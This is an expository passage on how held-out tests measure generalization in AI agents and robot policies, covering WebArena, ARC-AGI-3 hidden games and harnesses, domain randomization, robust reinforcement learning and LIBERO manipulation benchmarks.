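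### Matching the hold-out to the claim

Failing on human-designed levels is a serious fault in an agent meant to play Frogs, but not in one that only has to play the generator's levels. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) states this as a rule for benchmarks of language-model agents: the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out set should differ from the training set. The paper distinguishes four levels of generality and checks 33 benchmarks against them.

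| Level of generality | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | School maths problems of one kind | New samples from the same distribution | 1 of 2 |
| Task-specific | Booking a flight, even after the website changes | Samples from a shifted distribution | 4 of 10 |
| Domain-general | Any task on the web | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
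| General-purpose | Both web browsing and robotics | Whole domains | 0 of 3 |

On this scale, Procgen's unseen seeds support a distribution-specific claim, and human-designed levels begin to support a task-specific one. Only 8 of the 33 benchmarks had a suitable hold-out, and 17 had neither a hold-out nor an announced plan to add one. The count was lenient because a stated intention to add a hold-out was enough to pass. It also involved guesswork because many benchmarks lack a description of how general the agents are meant to be.

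Overfitting to a benchmark is a greater danger for agents than for the models inside them. A model's training text may include test questions, but a developer can write the answers directly into an agent's code. Many agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, so a lookup table of answers could in principle score 100%.

The main case in "AI Agents That Matter" is WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as Reddit and GitLab. The leading agent at the time, STeP, completed 35.8% of the tasks, over 10 points more than the runner-up. Its developers had written procedures for the particular tasks in the benchmark. To open a Reddit user's profile, for example, STeP added "/user/" and the username to the site's address, which would fail if the site changed its address format. Even small failure rates compound over a long task. If each procedure works 98% of the time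 and a task needs 20 of them, the whole task succeeds only 67% of the time.

STeP's developers aimed to automate a fixed list of known tasks, and its design is sensible for that purpose, so Kapoor and colleagues don't accuse them of cheating. But the leaderboard can mislead someone choosing an agent for other websites, because WebArena has no held-out tasks or sites to show how agents perform on unfamiliar ones. Kapoor and colleagues expect STeP to do drastically worse on new sites, which is plausible given its design, but they did not test this. They hold benchmark developers responsible for preventing shortcuts, since designing one good hold-out is easier than inspecting every agent.

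### ARC-AGI-3 and its hidden games

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, holds out whole games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small puzzle games made by an in-house studio. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and accepts a few keys and clicks. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal, so it has to work out both by playing. The benchmark therefore measures the agent's ability to learn during the test, unlike CoinRun, where the policy is frozen.

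The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test companies' models over the internet, which carries a small risk that the games leak. Only a few partners have access to the last 55, which are for a competition whose entries run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry whose agents try short series of actions and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. The entry trained no network weights on the test games and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

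The designers did not rely on secrecy alone, because the hidden test puzzles in the foundation's two earlier benchmarks had resembled the public ones. A company could have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train the model on the successful reasoning, repeating this until millions of examples covered the whole range. The hidden puzzles would then pose no new problem, just as unseen levels posed none in the bottom row of the CoinRun table, where the agent had trained on enough levels from the same source. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this has happened, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that Gemini 3's reasoning used the benchmark's colour codes (3 for green, 6 for magenta), which the prompt had not mentioned. This is good evidence that the model had trained on such puzzles, but it doesn't show how much of its score came from that.

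The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 use mechanics that mostly don't occur in the public ones. The studio also checked that the games were different enough. If a program that solved two games was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. The hidden games are also harder than the public ones, so a lower score on them could come from overfitting, the added difficulty, or both. The foundation never reports public-set scores on its official leaderboard.

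The agent earns (h/a)² for each level it finishes, where h is the number of moves a person needed and a is the number the agent needed, with a cap on the credit for beating the person. The person is roughly the median of those who finished the level, out of ten who tried the game. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count as zero. A score of 63% could mean that the agent finished every level with about 26% more moves than the person, or that it finished fewer levels more efficiently.

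At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Later that spring GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were still below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Scores were very different by September. The table combines the launch results with those in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) and the December results reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

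| Model | Results from | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The columns differ in the harness, the software that sends the game to the model and returns the model's moves. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 from the same two changes.

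An agent can overfit through its harness. To show this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested these on the rest. One of them raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but left it at 0% on another game, BP35. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success on seen games doesn't carry over to unseen ones. The example fits that conclusion badly, because TR87 was not among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness transferred to one unseen game but not another.

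*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes Astra's 99.9% to the harness. But according to ARC Prize, this adapter contains no strategy for these games. It gives the model a better memory, which the model used to master hidden games, taking fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. The standard column is still right for comparing companies on equal terms, but it is a poor measure of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game at all, since Gemini 4 Argon's score nearly doubles when the model can keep its reasoning.

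Practice on lookalike games is harder to rule out. A developer who has never seen the hidden games can still generate thousands in the same format, with the same grid and controls, and train on those. *ARC-AGI-3* counts this as overfitting to the domain. A test in a different format would be more informative. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in the first quarter of 2027.

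## Changing the simulator's physical parameters

New levels from the same generator leave the physics unchanged. A real robot's physical conditions change as motors weaken, floors get wet, a new battery adds weight or a busy computer delays commands. A physics engine stores mass, friction, delay and motor strength as numbers, so researchers can change them, keep the task the same and measure how the agent's score changes.

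### Inside, at the edge of and outside the training range

Let θ be the list of physical parameters. The dynamics become P_θ(s′ | s, a) and the expected return becomes J(π, θ), with θ in place of the context c. To test a policy, researchers freeze it, set θ, run a number of episodes, and repeat with other values of θ.

The meaning of the result depends on where θ lies relative to the training values. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulated humanoid robot in this way. Training randomizes friction from 0.2 to 1.1, body-part masses from 0.7 to 1.3 times normal, and the delay before each action from 20 to 60 milliseconds. Of the 31 test conditions, two are nominal, six lie inside the training ranges, eighteen lie at their edge, and five lie outside, such as friction of 0.1 or a delay of 80 milliseconds. Inside the ranges, the agent only has to interpolate, as on unseen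 CoinRun levels. Outside them, it has to extrapolate. Conditions at the edge fall in between, because the agent has trained on values to only one side of them.

If training keeps a parameter fixed, any change to it is outside the range. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, commanded a simulated humanoid to walk at 0.8 metres per second. A policy trained with varied parameters averaged 0.42 under nominal conditions and 0.17 with joint damping and friction at the limits of their training ranges. When the team added springs to the joints, which training had never included, its speed was 0.00. (Even the nominal test used a different physics engine from training, which may explain why 0.42 is so far below the command.)

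### A controller with one parameter

A very small example shows why a policy can be robust to one change and fragile under another. Let x be the distance from a target. At each step the agent commands a move of k·x towards the target, and the motor delivers b times the command:

x′ = x − b·k·x.

The policy has one parameter, the gain k, and b is the motor's strength. Each step multiplies the distance by r = 1 − b·k, so from a start at x = 1 the distances are 1, r, r² and so on. The policy's score is the sum of the squared distances, and lower is better. The sum is 1/(1 − r²) if r lies between −1 and 1, and grows without limit otherwise.

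| Gain | Weak motor, b = 0.5 | Nominal motor, b = 1 | Strong motor, b = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1.33 | 1.00 | diverges |
| k = 0.6 | 1.96 | 1.19 | 1.07 |

A developer who tunes the gain at b = 1 will choose k = 1, which reaches the target in one step. With the strong motor, that policy overshoots to −1.1, then to 1.21, and moves farther from the target each time. The gentler policy, k = 0.6, overshoots only to −0.26 and settles. With the weak motor, k = 1 does better because the gentler policy is too slow. Testing only stronger motors would therefore make k = 0.6 look more robust, and testing only weaker ones would favour k = 1.

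None of this loss comes from added difficulty, because a policy tuned to a known b would use k = 1/b and score 1.00 in all three columns.

Delay can keep the distance from settling even when the motor is nominal. If each command takes effect one step late, k = 1 produces the distances 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, repeating forever, while k = 0.6 still settles.

A small error in the simulator can be enough to make a policy fail. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the system's state, x, grows by 5% per step without control, but engineers estimate 1%. The cost function penalizes control effort heavily, so the best policy for the estimated system removes only 4.24% of x per step. In the true system, x still grows by 0.76% per step, and the cost is infinite.

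### Average, worst case and worst fraction

Once researchers have measured J(π, θ) at many settings, they need to summarize it. The average score is the mean over all settings. The worst-case score is the lowest value at any setting. The worst-fraction score is the mean over, say, the lowest-scoring fifth of the settings. Suppose three agents each face ten settings, with these success rates:

| Agent | Success rates | Average | Worst case | Worst fifth |
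|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% in nine settings, 5% in one | 86% | 5% | 50% |
| B | 80% in all ten | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| C | 90% in eight settings, 45% in two | 81% | 45% | 45% |

The average ranks A first despite its near-total failure in one setting. Like any benchmark average, it also depends on how often the test includes each setting. The worst case ranks A last because it counts only each agent's lowest score. The worst fifth ranks A above C, although A has the more severe failure, because A's worst fifth also includes a success. None of the three scores identifies the settings where an agent fails, so *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting results for groups of conditions as well as the average.

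The worst measured success rate is also sensitive to noise. If an agent truly succeeds 80% of the time at each of 100 settings, and researchers run 100 episodes at each, the lowest measured rate will be around 70%. Selecting the lowest result underestimates performance for the same reason that selecting the highest overestimates it. Rerunning the worst setting with new episodes corrects this bias, but a grid can still miss a bad setting between its points. The number of settings grows quickly as the grid gets finer, and ten values for each of three parameters already make 1,000.

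### Domain randomization

Domain randomization trains one policy across many values of θ. The algorithm is short:

1. Choose which parameters to vary, and a distribution for each.
2. Draw a value of θ and set the simulator to it.
3. Run the policy and record the returns.
4. Update the policy to raise its average return over the draws.
5. Draw new values and repeat.

The objective is to maximize the average of J(π, θ) over the chosen distribution. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, studied this procedure for linear systems like the one above. Drawing new systems at every update produced better and more consistent controllers than reusing a fixed set, much as agents trained on more CoinRun levels did better on unseen levels. Their proof that the method finds the best controller holds only if the parameter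 range is very narrow and the starting controller already works on every system in that range.

The distributions for randomized parameters must be chosen carefully. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a default procedure that draws static and sliding friction separately, then lowers sliding friction to the static value wherever it is higher, because sliding friction cannot physically exceed static friction. This makes the two values equal far too often. The bicycle's developers instead drew sliding friction first, then drew static friction from the values above it. *Physical AI* also describes an automatic version of randomization, which widens each parameter's range once the policy performs well enough within the current one.

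A policy trained with randomization usually performs worse in a given condition than one tuned to it, because it must also handle conditions that call for different actions. If the three motors in the example are equally likely, the gain with the lowest average cost is about 0.69. With the nominal motor, its cost is 1.11, 11% higher than that of the gain tuned to that motor. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a robot policy trained across very different dynamics may move cautiously even on the nominal machine. It recommends measuring the robot's parameters as well as is practical and randomizing only around the remaining uncertainty.

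Randomized training lowers performance under nominal conditions by varying amounts, sometimes by almost nothing. The bicycle robot performed about equally well in simulation with and without it. In *GzDRL* (2026), a drone balancing a pendulum scored 398 during training with mass, inertia and motor timing varied by up to 10%, and 428 during training with fixed values. These scores don't show how much randomization lowers nominal performance, because the randomized policy was scored under varied conditions. On 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters, the randomized policy scored 643 and the fixed one 440. That is a large advantage, but it doesn't clearly show that the fixed policy overfit, because that policy did no worse under varied conditions than it had in its own training. Testing both policies at the nominal setting would have shown whether randomization lowered nominal performance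 and whether the fixed policy had overfit.

Some of the lost performance comes from the policy not knowing θ. In the example, an agent with memory could use k = 0.6 for one step, calculate b from how far it moved, and reach the target on the next step. Its cost would be 1.49, 1.16 and 1.07 with the weak, nominal and strong motors, no higher than if it used k = 0.6 throughout. A policy network with memory can learn to do something similar.

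### Robust reinforcement learning

Robust reinforcement learning replaces the average by the worst case. It looks for the policy whose lowest J(π, θ) over a set of allowed dynamics is as high as possible. In the example, the two objectives lead to different gains:

| Objective | Gain | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2.1 | Average cost | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost | 0.69 | 1.75 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.75 |
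| Lowest worst cost | 0.77 | 1.61 | 1.06 | 1.61 | 1.43 | 1.61 |

Here the worst-case policy happens to be better with the nominal motor, but it loses that advantage if the set is extended to motors up to b = 4. The worst-case gain must then fall to 0.44, and the nominal cost rises to 1.45. Adding an implausible extreme to the set therefore makes the worst-case policy perform worse under every ordinary condition.

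Nobody can calculate the worst case for a simulated robot exactly, so most algorithms train an adversary to look for it. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a second network applies limited force to the robot. The algorithm alternates between training the robot's policy against the current adversary and training the adversary to lower the robot's return. Other methods let the adversary change the robot's actions, its observations or the simulator's parameters.

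A policy can also overfit to its adversary. In *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), one adversary for a pole-balancing task quickly settled on a small mass and never changed it, so the agent learned to handle that mass and did poorly at others. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues found in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) that newly trained adversaries could easily defeat a policy trained against only one. Training against a randomly chosen member of a group of adversaries made policies more robust. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024), strong adversarial disturbances during training sharply lowered average performance on some tasks, including the simulated runner HalfCheetah, while weak ones preserved it.

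*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on five simulated bodies, varying three parameters of each over wide ranges. Higher scores are better, and they are scaled so that TD3, a standard algorithm trained at one setting, gets 0 and M2TD3, whose adversary chooses the parameters, gets 1.

| Method | Average over settings | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, nominal training | 0 | 0 |
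| Domain randomization | 1.68 | 0.52 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | −0.30 | 0.33 |

Each method did best on the score it was built to optimize. RARL did better than TD3 in the worst setting but worse on average across the range. M2TD3's lead over domain randomization in the worst setting is uncertain because results varied widely between training runs. On the task of standing up from the floor, the spread between runs was several times the difference between the two methods.

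### Five training ranges and two tests

To study how wide the training range should be, Hamed, Naik and colleagues varied the training range and the test conditions separately in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (July 2026). They trained three algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2) on 18 simulated control tasks with five levels of coverage, changing mass, joint damping, motor strength, friction and limb length. The table gives two of the ranges as multiples of the nominal value.

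| Training | Mass | Friction | Nominal-centred test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1 | 1 | Outside, except the nominal point | Outside |
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | Inside | Outside |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.40 | Inside | Partly inside |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | Inside | Inside |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–2.00 | Inside | Inside |

The nominal-centred test draws from the Narrow ranges. The shifted test leaves out that central region and draws masses, for example, from 0.70 to 0.85 or 1.15 to 1.30. Each test has 15 fixed environments, with ten episodes in each.

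Widening the training range did not steadily improve either score. On the nominal-centred test, Narrow training often beat nominal training, but widening the range further could undo the gain. Only the Broad and Extensive ranges covered all the conditions in the shifted test, yet training on them did not consistently beat Narrow or Moderate training. In one task, where a simulated finger spins an object, Narrow training did well on shifted conditions outside its range. No algorithm consistently benefited more than the others.

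A likely reason is that a range can include a condition without giving the agent much practice on it. If the simulator draws the five parameters independently and uniformly, all five fall in the shifted ranges in only about 3% of Broad draws and 0.2% of Extensive ones. Hamed and colleagues likewise cite experience being spread thinner and the harder learning problem. However, they tested only the best training run for each combination, so the plots show what a lucky run can achieve, and a typical run may respond differently to wider training.

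### How much robust methods gain

*RobustRLlib*, from October 2026, is the broadest comparison of robust methods so far. Its main test covers 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 changed conditions in running, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm five times and ran 20 episodes per condition. They sorted the conditions into four levels, Q1 to Q4. For the running robots, gravity, body shape and motor strength change by 10% at Q1, 20% at Q2, 30% at Q3 and 40% at Q4, in both directions. (Other tasks have their own steps. For a reaching arm, Q1 already cuts motor strength to 0.4 times normal.)

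On a scale where 0 is usually a random policy and 100 a strong reference, the robust algorithms as a group scored 10.3 points above the standard ones at Q1 (the smallest changes) and 5.1 points above at Q4 (the largest). Both groups got worse as the changes grew. It is surprising that the lead was largest at Q1, because robustness should matter more when the changes are larger. The lead may shrink at Q4 because every agent is failing. Some of the lead may also have little to do with robustness, since the robust methods build on different standard algorithms, some stronger than others.

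Comparing each robust method with the standard algorithm it was built on is fairer. "Online" methods learn while acting in the simulator, and "offline" methods learn from a fixed set of recordings.

| Type of method | Gain over own base algorithm | 95% interval | Methods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the training environment | +6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 | 2 |
| Online, changes the learning rule | +5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 | 3 |
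| Offline, changes the learning rule | +3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 | 1 |
| Offline, generates possible futures | +2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 | 3 |
| Offline, changes the data | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 | 1 |

The methods that generate possible futures illustrate the difference. They beat the average standard algorithm by 9.8 points but their own base algorithm by only 2.5, with an interval that includes zero. The gain of 5.5 points is also less certain, because two of the three methods behind it trained for about 5 million steps, following their published settings, while their base algorithm trained for 2 million. The environment-changing methods, which include domain randomization, had the same training budget as their base algorithms, so their gain is the most convincing in the table.

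Domain randomization in this comparison varied the running robots' parameters by only 10%, so Q1 is at the edge of its training range and Q2 to Q4 are outside it. In a separate test on Hopper, a one-legged robot, domain randomization had the best online scores under changed dynamics and under delay, even though its training had not included delay. Robustness to one change can therefore carry over to another, but the test used only one robot, and a different method scored best when the observations or actions were disturbed.

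Chen and colleagues tested their strongest online and offline algorithms on Hopper and on an arm that pushes objects, changing several things at once. Both algorithms fell below half their nominal scores, a larger drop than any single change caused.

A high success rate outside the training range can also hide unsafe behavior. In another test, a robot arm trained with domain randomization opened a drawer in 99.6% of episodes with friction, mass or delay set beyond the training values, but it exceeded its joint strain limit in every episode. When training also penalized uncertain safety outcomes, the arm opened the drawer equally often and stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes.

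### When training already covers the test

When domain randomization varies friction from 0.2 to 1.1 during training, a test at 0.5 falls within the range the agent has practiced on, so a good score there is not evidence of robustness to unfamiliar conditions. This problem affects comparisons such as *RRLS*, where domain randomization trained across the tested ranges and TD3 trained at one setting. Domain randomization's lead shows that practice across those settings helps, but it gives little evidence about performance outside them.

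Testing an agent within its training range is still useful. Hamed and colleagues show that an agent can train on a range and fail to learn it well. If the real robot's friction will stay between 0.2 and 1.1, performance inside that range is also what matters to its owner.

To test for more, developers have to keep something out of training: values beyond the range, a gap in its middle, or a parameter that training never varies. How hard the test is depends heavily on what they hold out. When Cha and colleagues widened all their training ranges by 10%, the success rate of the policy trained with domain randomization fell only from 94.1% to 89.5%, but most values drawn from the wider ranges were still inside the old ones. The team also describes the test's friction, 0.7 to 1.3 times nominal, as far outside the training bounds, but their list of training settings gives 0.6 to 1.4, which includes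 that whole range. The joint springs that stopped the same kind of policy completely were a much stronger test of unfamiliar physics.

Held-out values also stop being useful as tests once training covers them. If developers see an agent fail at friction 0.1 and extend its training down to 0.05, they need a new test value. They can't keep choosing more extreme values indefinitely, because the task eventually becomes impossible. With b = 0 in the control example, the motor does nothing and every gain fails. As with the wet apples, training a fresh agent at the extreme setting can help show whether the task is impossible there or the original agent failed to generalize.

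## Changing the scene in robot manipulation tests

Changing friction or mass doesn't change the robot's camera images. A policy that works from images can also fail because an object has moved or the scene looks different. Researchers have studied such failures most thoroughly with LIBERO, a 2023 set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate or groceries in a basket. Most of the policies tested on it are vision-language-action models, neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Many of these succeed in more than 95% of LIBERO's standard episodes.

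### A test that nearly repeats its training tasks

LIBERO's four suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, contain ten tasks each. Developers train a policy on recorded demonstrations and then usually run 50 test episodes per task. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, compare a test task with its training counterpart by splitting each into parts: the instruction l, the visual surroundings W, the objects O, their starting positions R₀ and the success check G. The test task has

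l′ = l, W′ = W, O′ = O, G′ = G, and R₀′ ≈ R₀.

Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice in the images. Like CoinRun's unseen levels, the standard test measures interpolation, but over a much narrower range. A high score is good evidence that an arm can repeat known tasks at an unchanging workstation, but poor evidence that it uses the images to find the bowl or follows the instruction. A policy can succeed without doing either if the bowl is always in almost the same place and the scene always comes with the same instruction.

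Zhou and colleagues broke these regularities one at a time. In one task, the arm has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, it grasped at the air, and when they gave it a nonsense instruction, it still fetched the salad dressing. They also moved the target by increasing distances. Two policies, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded once the target had moved more than 0.2 units, and the stronger π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4.

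In the full benchmark, policies that scored above 90% on standard LIBERO fell to as low as 0% when objects changed places or the instruction named a different task. On the Goal suite with changed positions, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 had a 0% success rate. The drop in success with changed positions is direct evidence of overfitting, provided the new positions are no harder to reach. Naming a different task tests whether the policy follows instructions, which is a separate ability, but a policy that picks its task from the scene will fail for a related reason.

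### Seven kinds of change

Scores of 0% do not distinguish a slightly better policy from a slightly worse one. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a finer test of 10,030 altered tasks, each with one of seven kinds of change. Under the official rules, as described in *DIVA* (2026), the policy trains only on standard LIBERO demonstrations, and every altered task counts equally in the total. The table shows two policies from the original study and one, ABot-M0, that *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested in autumn 2026.

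| Change | Altered tasks | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's starting pose | 1,550 | 3.5% | 31.9% | 60.8% |
| Camera viewpoint | 1,599 | 0.8% | 56.4% | 65.7% |
| Object layout | 1,525 | 28.5% | 74.2% | 79.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 1,537 | 23.0% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| Image noise | 1,601 | 15.2% | 75.8% | 90.2% |
| Background | 1,076 | 34.8% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
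| Lighting | 1,142 | 8.1% | 88.7% | 94.9% |
| All altered tasks | 10,030 | 15.6% | 69.6% | 80.03% |
| Standard LIBERO | – | 76.5% | 97.1% | 96.75% |

OpenVLA-OFT and ABot-M0 are practically tied on standard LIBERO but ten points apart on the altered tasks. Another 2026 system, described in *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues), reached 77.3% on the altered tasks, so policies have become much less fragile since OpenVLA, even without training on altered scenes.

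Systems are still weakest when the camera or the starting pose changes. The system in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) follows this pattern, scoring 66.0% when the starting pose changes and 69.7% when the camera changes, against 98.3% when the lighting changes. This is probably because moving the camera or changing the starting pose alters how an object's place in the image relates to the movement needed to reach it, while new lighting does not.

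Training on altered scenes helps show how much of the loss comes from added difficulty. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings made in such scenes, and its success with changed cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The version without this training scored 97.6% under nominal conditions, so a moved camera makes the tasks only slightly harder for a policy that has trained for it. The same training raised success with changed starting poses only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The later system reached 66.0% with changed starting poses, so many of those tasks are possible, but this result doesn't establish how many.

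LIBERO-Plus also sorts its tasks into five difficulty levels. According to *See What Matters* (2026), the level depends on how many of four reference models completed the task. A task may therefore rank as hard only because those four models share a weakness.

Fei and colleagues also blacked out camera images to find out why some changes do so little harm. When every image was black, success was close to zero. When only the external camera's image was black, three policies that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes. The wrist camera sees the object from close up, where changes to the room's lighting matter less. It also helps when the external camera moves. OpenVLA-OFT had a success rate of 56.4% on the camera tasks, compared with 10.4% for a version without wrist images.

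Rewording the instruction caused the second-smallest average loss, 25.3 points. Fei and colleagues suspected that policies coped with new wording by ignoring the instruction. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite and much worse only on the Long suite. When the instruction asked for tomato sauce in a scene where training had always asked for alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the old task. The explanation fits OpenVLA-OFT well, but OpenVLA lost 49.7 points to rewording, so the words must have affected its behaviour.

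### Changes during the episode

LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus make every change before the arm starts moving. *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, from October 2026, has 22 static shifts and 20 runtime shifts, which happen during the task. For example, the target moves during the approach, a camera cuts out, or the object drops on the way to the basket. Mass, friction and other physical parameters stay fixed. The developers picked eight test tasks at random, two from each suite. Over six rounds, they reviewed almost 20,000 videos covering every altered task and removed invalid combinations of task and shift. They tested 17 published policies. Many had probably trained on the ordinary versions of the eight tasks, so the main results measure performance on familiar tasks in new conditions.

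Runtime shifts lowered success by 26.5 percentage points on average, and static shifts by 32.1. The table shows seven of the policies.

| Policy | No shift | Static shifts | Runtime shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four suites | 92.5% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
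| OpenVLA-OFT, also trained on LIBERO-Plus data | 92.1% | 59.2% | 63.8% |

FastWAM ranked second of the 17 without a shift but tied for tenth under static shifts, while π0.5 rose from seventh to fourth. Someone who chose between them by the standard score would pick the less robust one. Much of FastWAM's drop comes from altered cameras and degraded images, where it succeeded in only 5.2% of episodes, so FastWAM might be the better choice for a robot with clean, firmly fixed cameras.

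The averages also combine very easy shifts with ones that most policies almost always fail. With a fixed delay, or a change in how often the policy acts, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded at most 5% of the time. The other two, LingBot-VA and X-VLA, still succeeded 86.7% and 71.7% of the time, which shows that the delayed tasks are possible.

### Freezing the camera image

An arm may fail after a change because it does not use the new images, or because the new images confuse it. To separate the two, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compares live images with frozen ones. In a frozen run, the policy goes on receiving the last image from before the change, for one-eighth of the steps that it normally needs for the task. Let S₁ be the success rate with the change and S₀ the rate without it. The feedback gain is

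G = (S₁,live − S₁,frozen) − (S₀,live − S₀,frozen).

The second bracket measures how much fresh images help before the change, and G measures whether they help more after it. For OpenVLA-OFT with a moving target, G = (5.4 − 0.0) − (97.1 − 45.6) = −46.1 points.

Most values of G were negative, but fresh images can help even when G is negative. In the example, they raised success from 0% to 5.4%. G is so negative because the policy almost always fails after the target moves, which leaves little room for live and frozen runs to differ. The underlying success rates are more informative than G.

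| Change during the episode | π0.5, live | π0.5, frozen | Cosmos Policy, live | Cosmos Policy, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object drops | 65.3% | 19.4% | 32.5% | 3.8% |
| Target moves | 50.4% | 41.3% | 21.7% | 15.0% |
| Camera moves | 16.3% | 38.8% | 75.8% | 85.6% |
| Obstacle appears in the path | 21.1% | 41.3% | 9.0% | 50.0% |

After a drop, π0.5 uses the new images to find the object. When the camera moves or an obstacle appears, both policies do better with the old image than with the new one. Seeing the obstacle seems to disrupt them more than its physical presence does, much as the motionless opponent in Pong may have disrupted agents that had never seen one.

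Taking in new images more often did not reliably help either. Across five runtime shifts, average success was 21.6% when policies carried out a whole series of movements before taking in a new image, 24.1% when they carried out half of the series, and 19.2% when they carried out an eighth.

When the arm paused after the scene changed, four of the five policies studied closely succeeded about as often as in ordinary episodes. Cosmos Policy's success rate with a moved target rose from 21.7% to 98.1%. A pause alone should not help a policy find an object in a new place, so the change may not have stayed in effect in those runs.

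### Have the policies memorized their movements?

Zhou and colleagues concluded in 2025 that high LIBERO scores came from rote memorization of action sequences and scene layouts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, by a group including several of the same researchers, rightly stops short of that conclusion, partly because "memorization" can refer to different faults.

The evidence is mostly against memorization in the sense of the arm replaying a fixed movement whatever the cameras show. Changing the images would not affect such a replay, but black images bring success to nearly zero, and briefly freezing the image cut OpenVLA-OFT's success by about half even when the scene was unchanged.

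There is strong evidence that some policies recognize the scene and carry out the task associated with it, regardless of the instruction. The tomato-sauce test is the clearest case, because the arm reached for the other object even though the requested one was in view.

It is still unclear why π0.5 reaches for an object's usual place, but it succeeded in about 73% of *LIBERO-Pro2.0* episodes in which the target started in a new position or at a new angle. It must therefore be locating objects to some extent, at least for changes of that size.

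### Training on altered scenes

Developers can add altered scenes to the training data, much as domain randomization varies physical parameters. Training on Fei and colleagues' extra recordings raised the score on LIBERO-Plus from 67.9% to 79.5%. But on the static shifts of *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the policy scored 59.2% with this extra training and 59.3% without it. Each of these two scores comes from roughly 5,000 episodes, so the test might have missed a gain of one or two points on these eight tasks by chance, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the gain on LIBERO-Plus.

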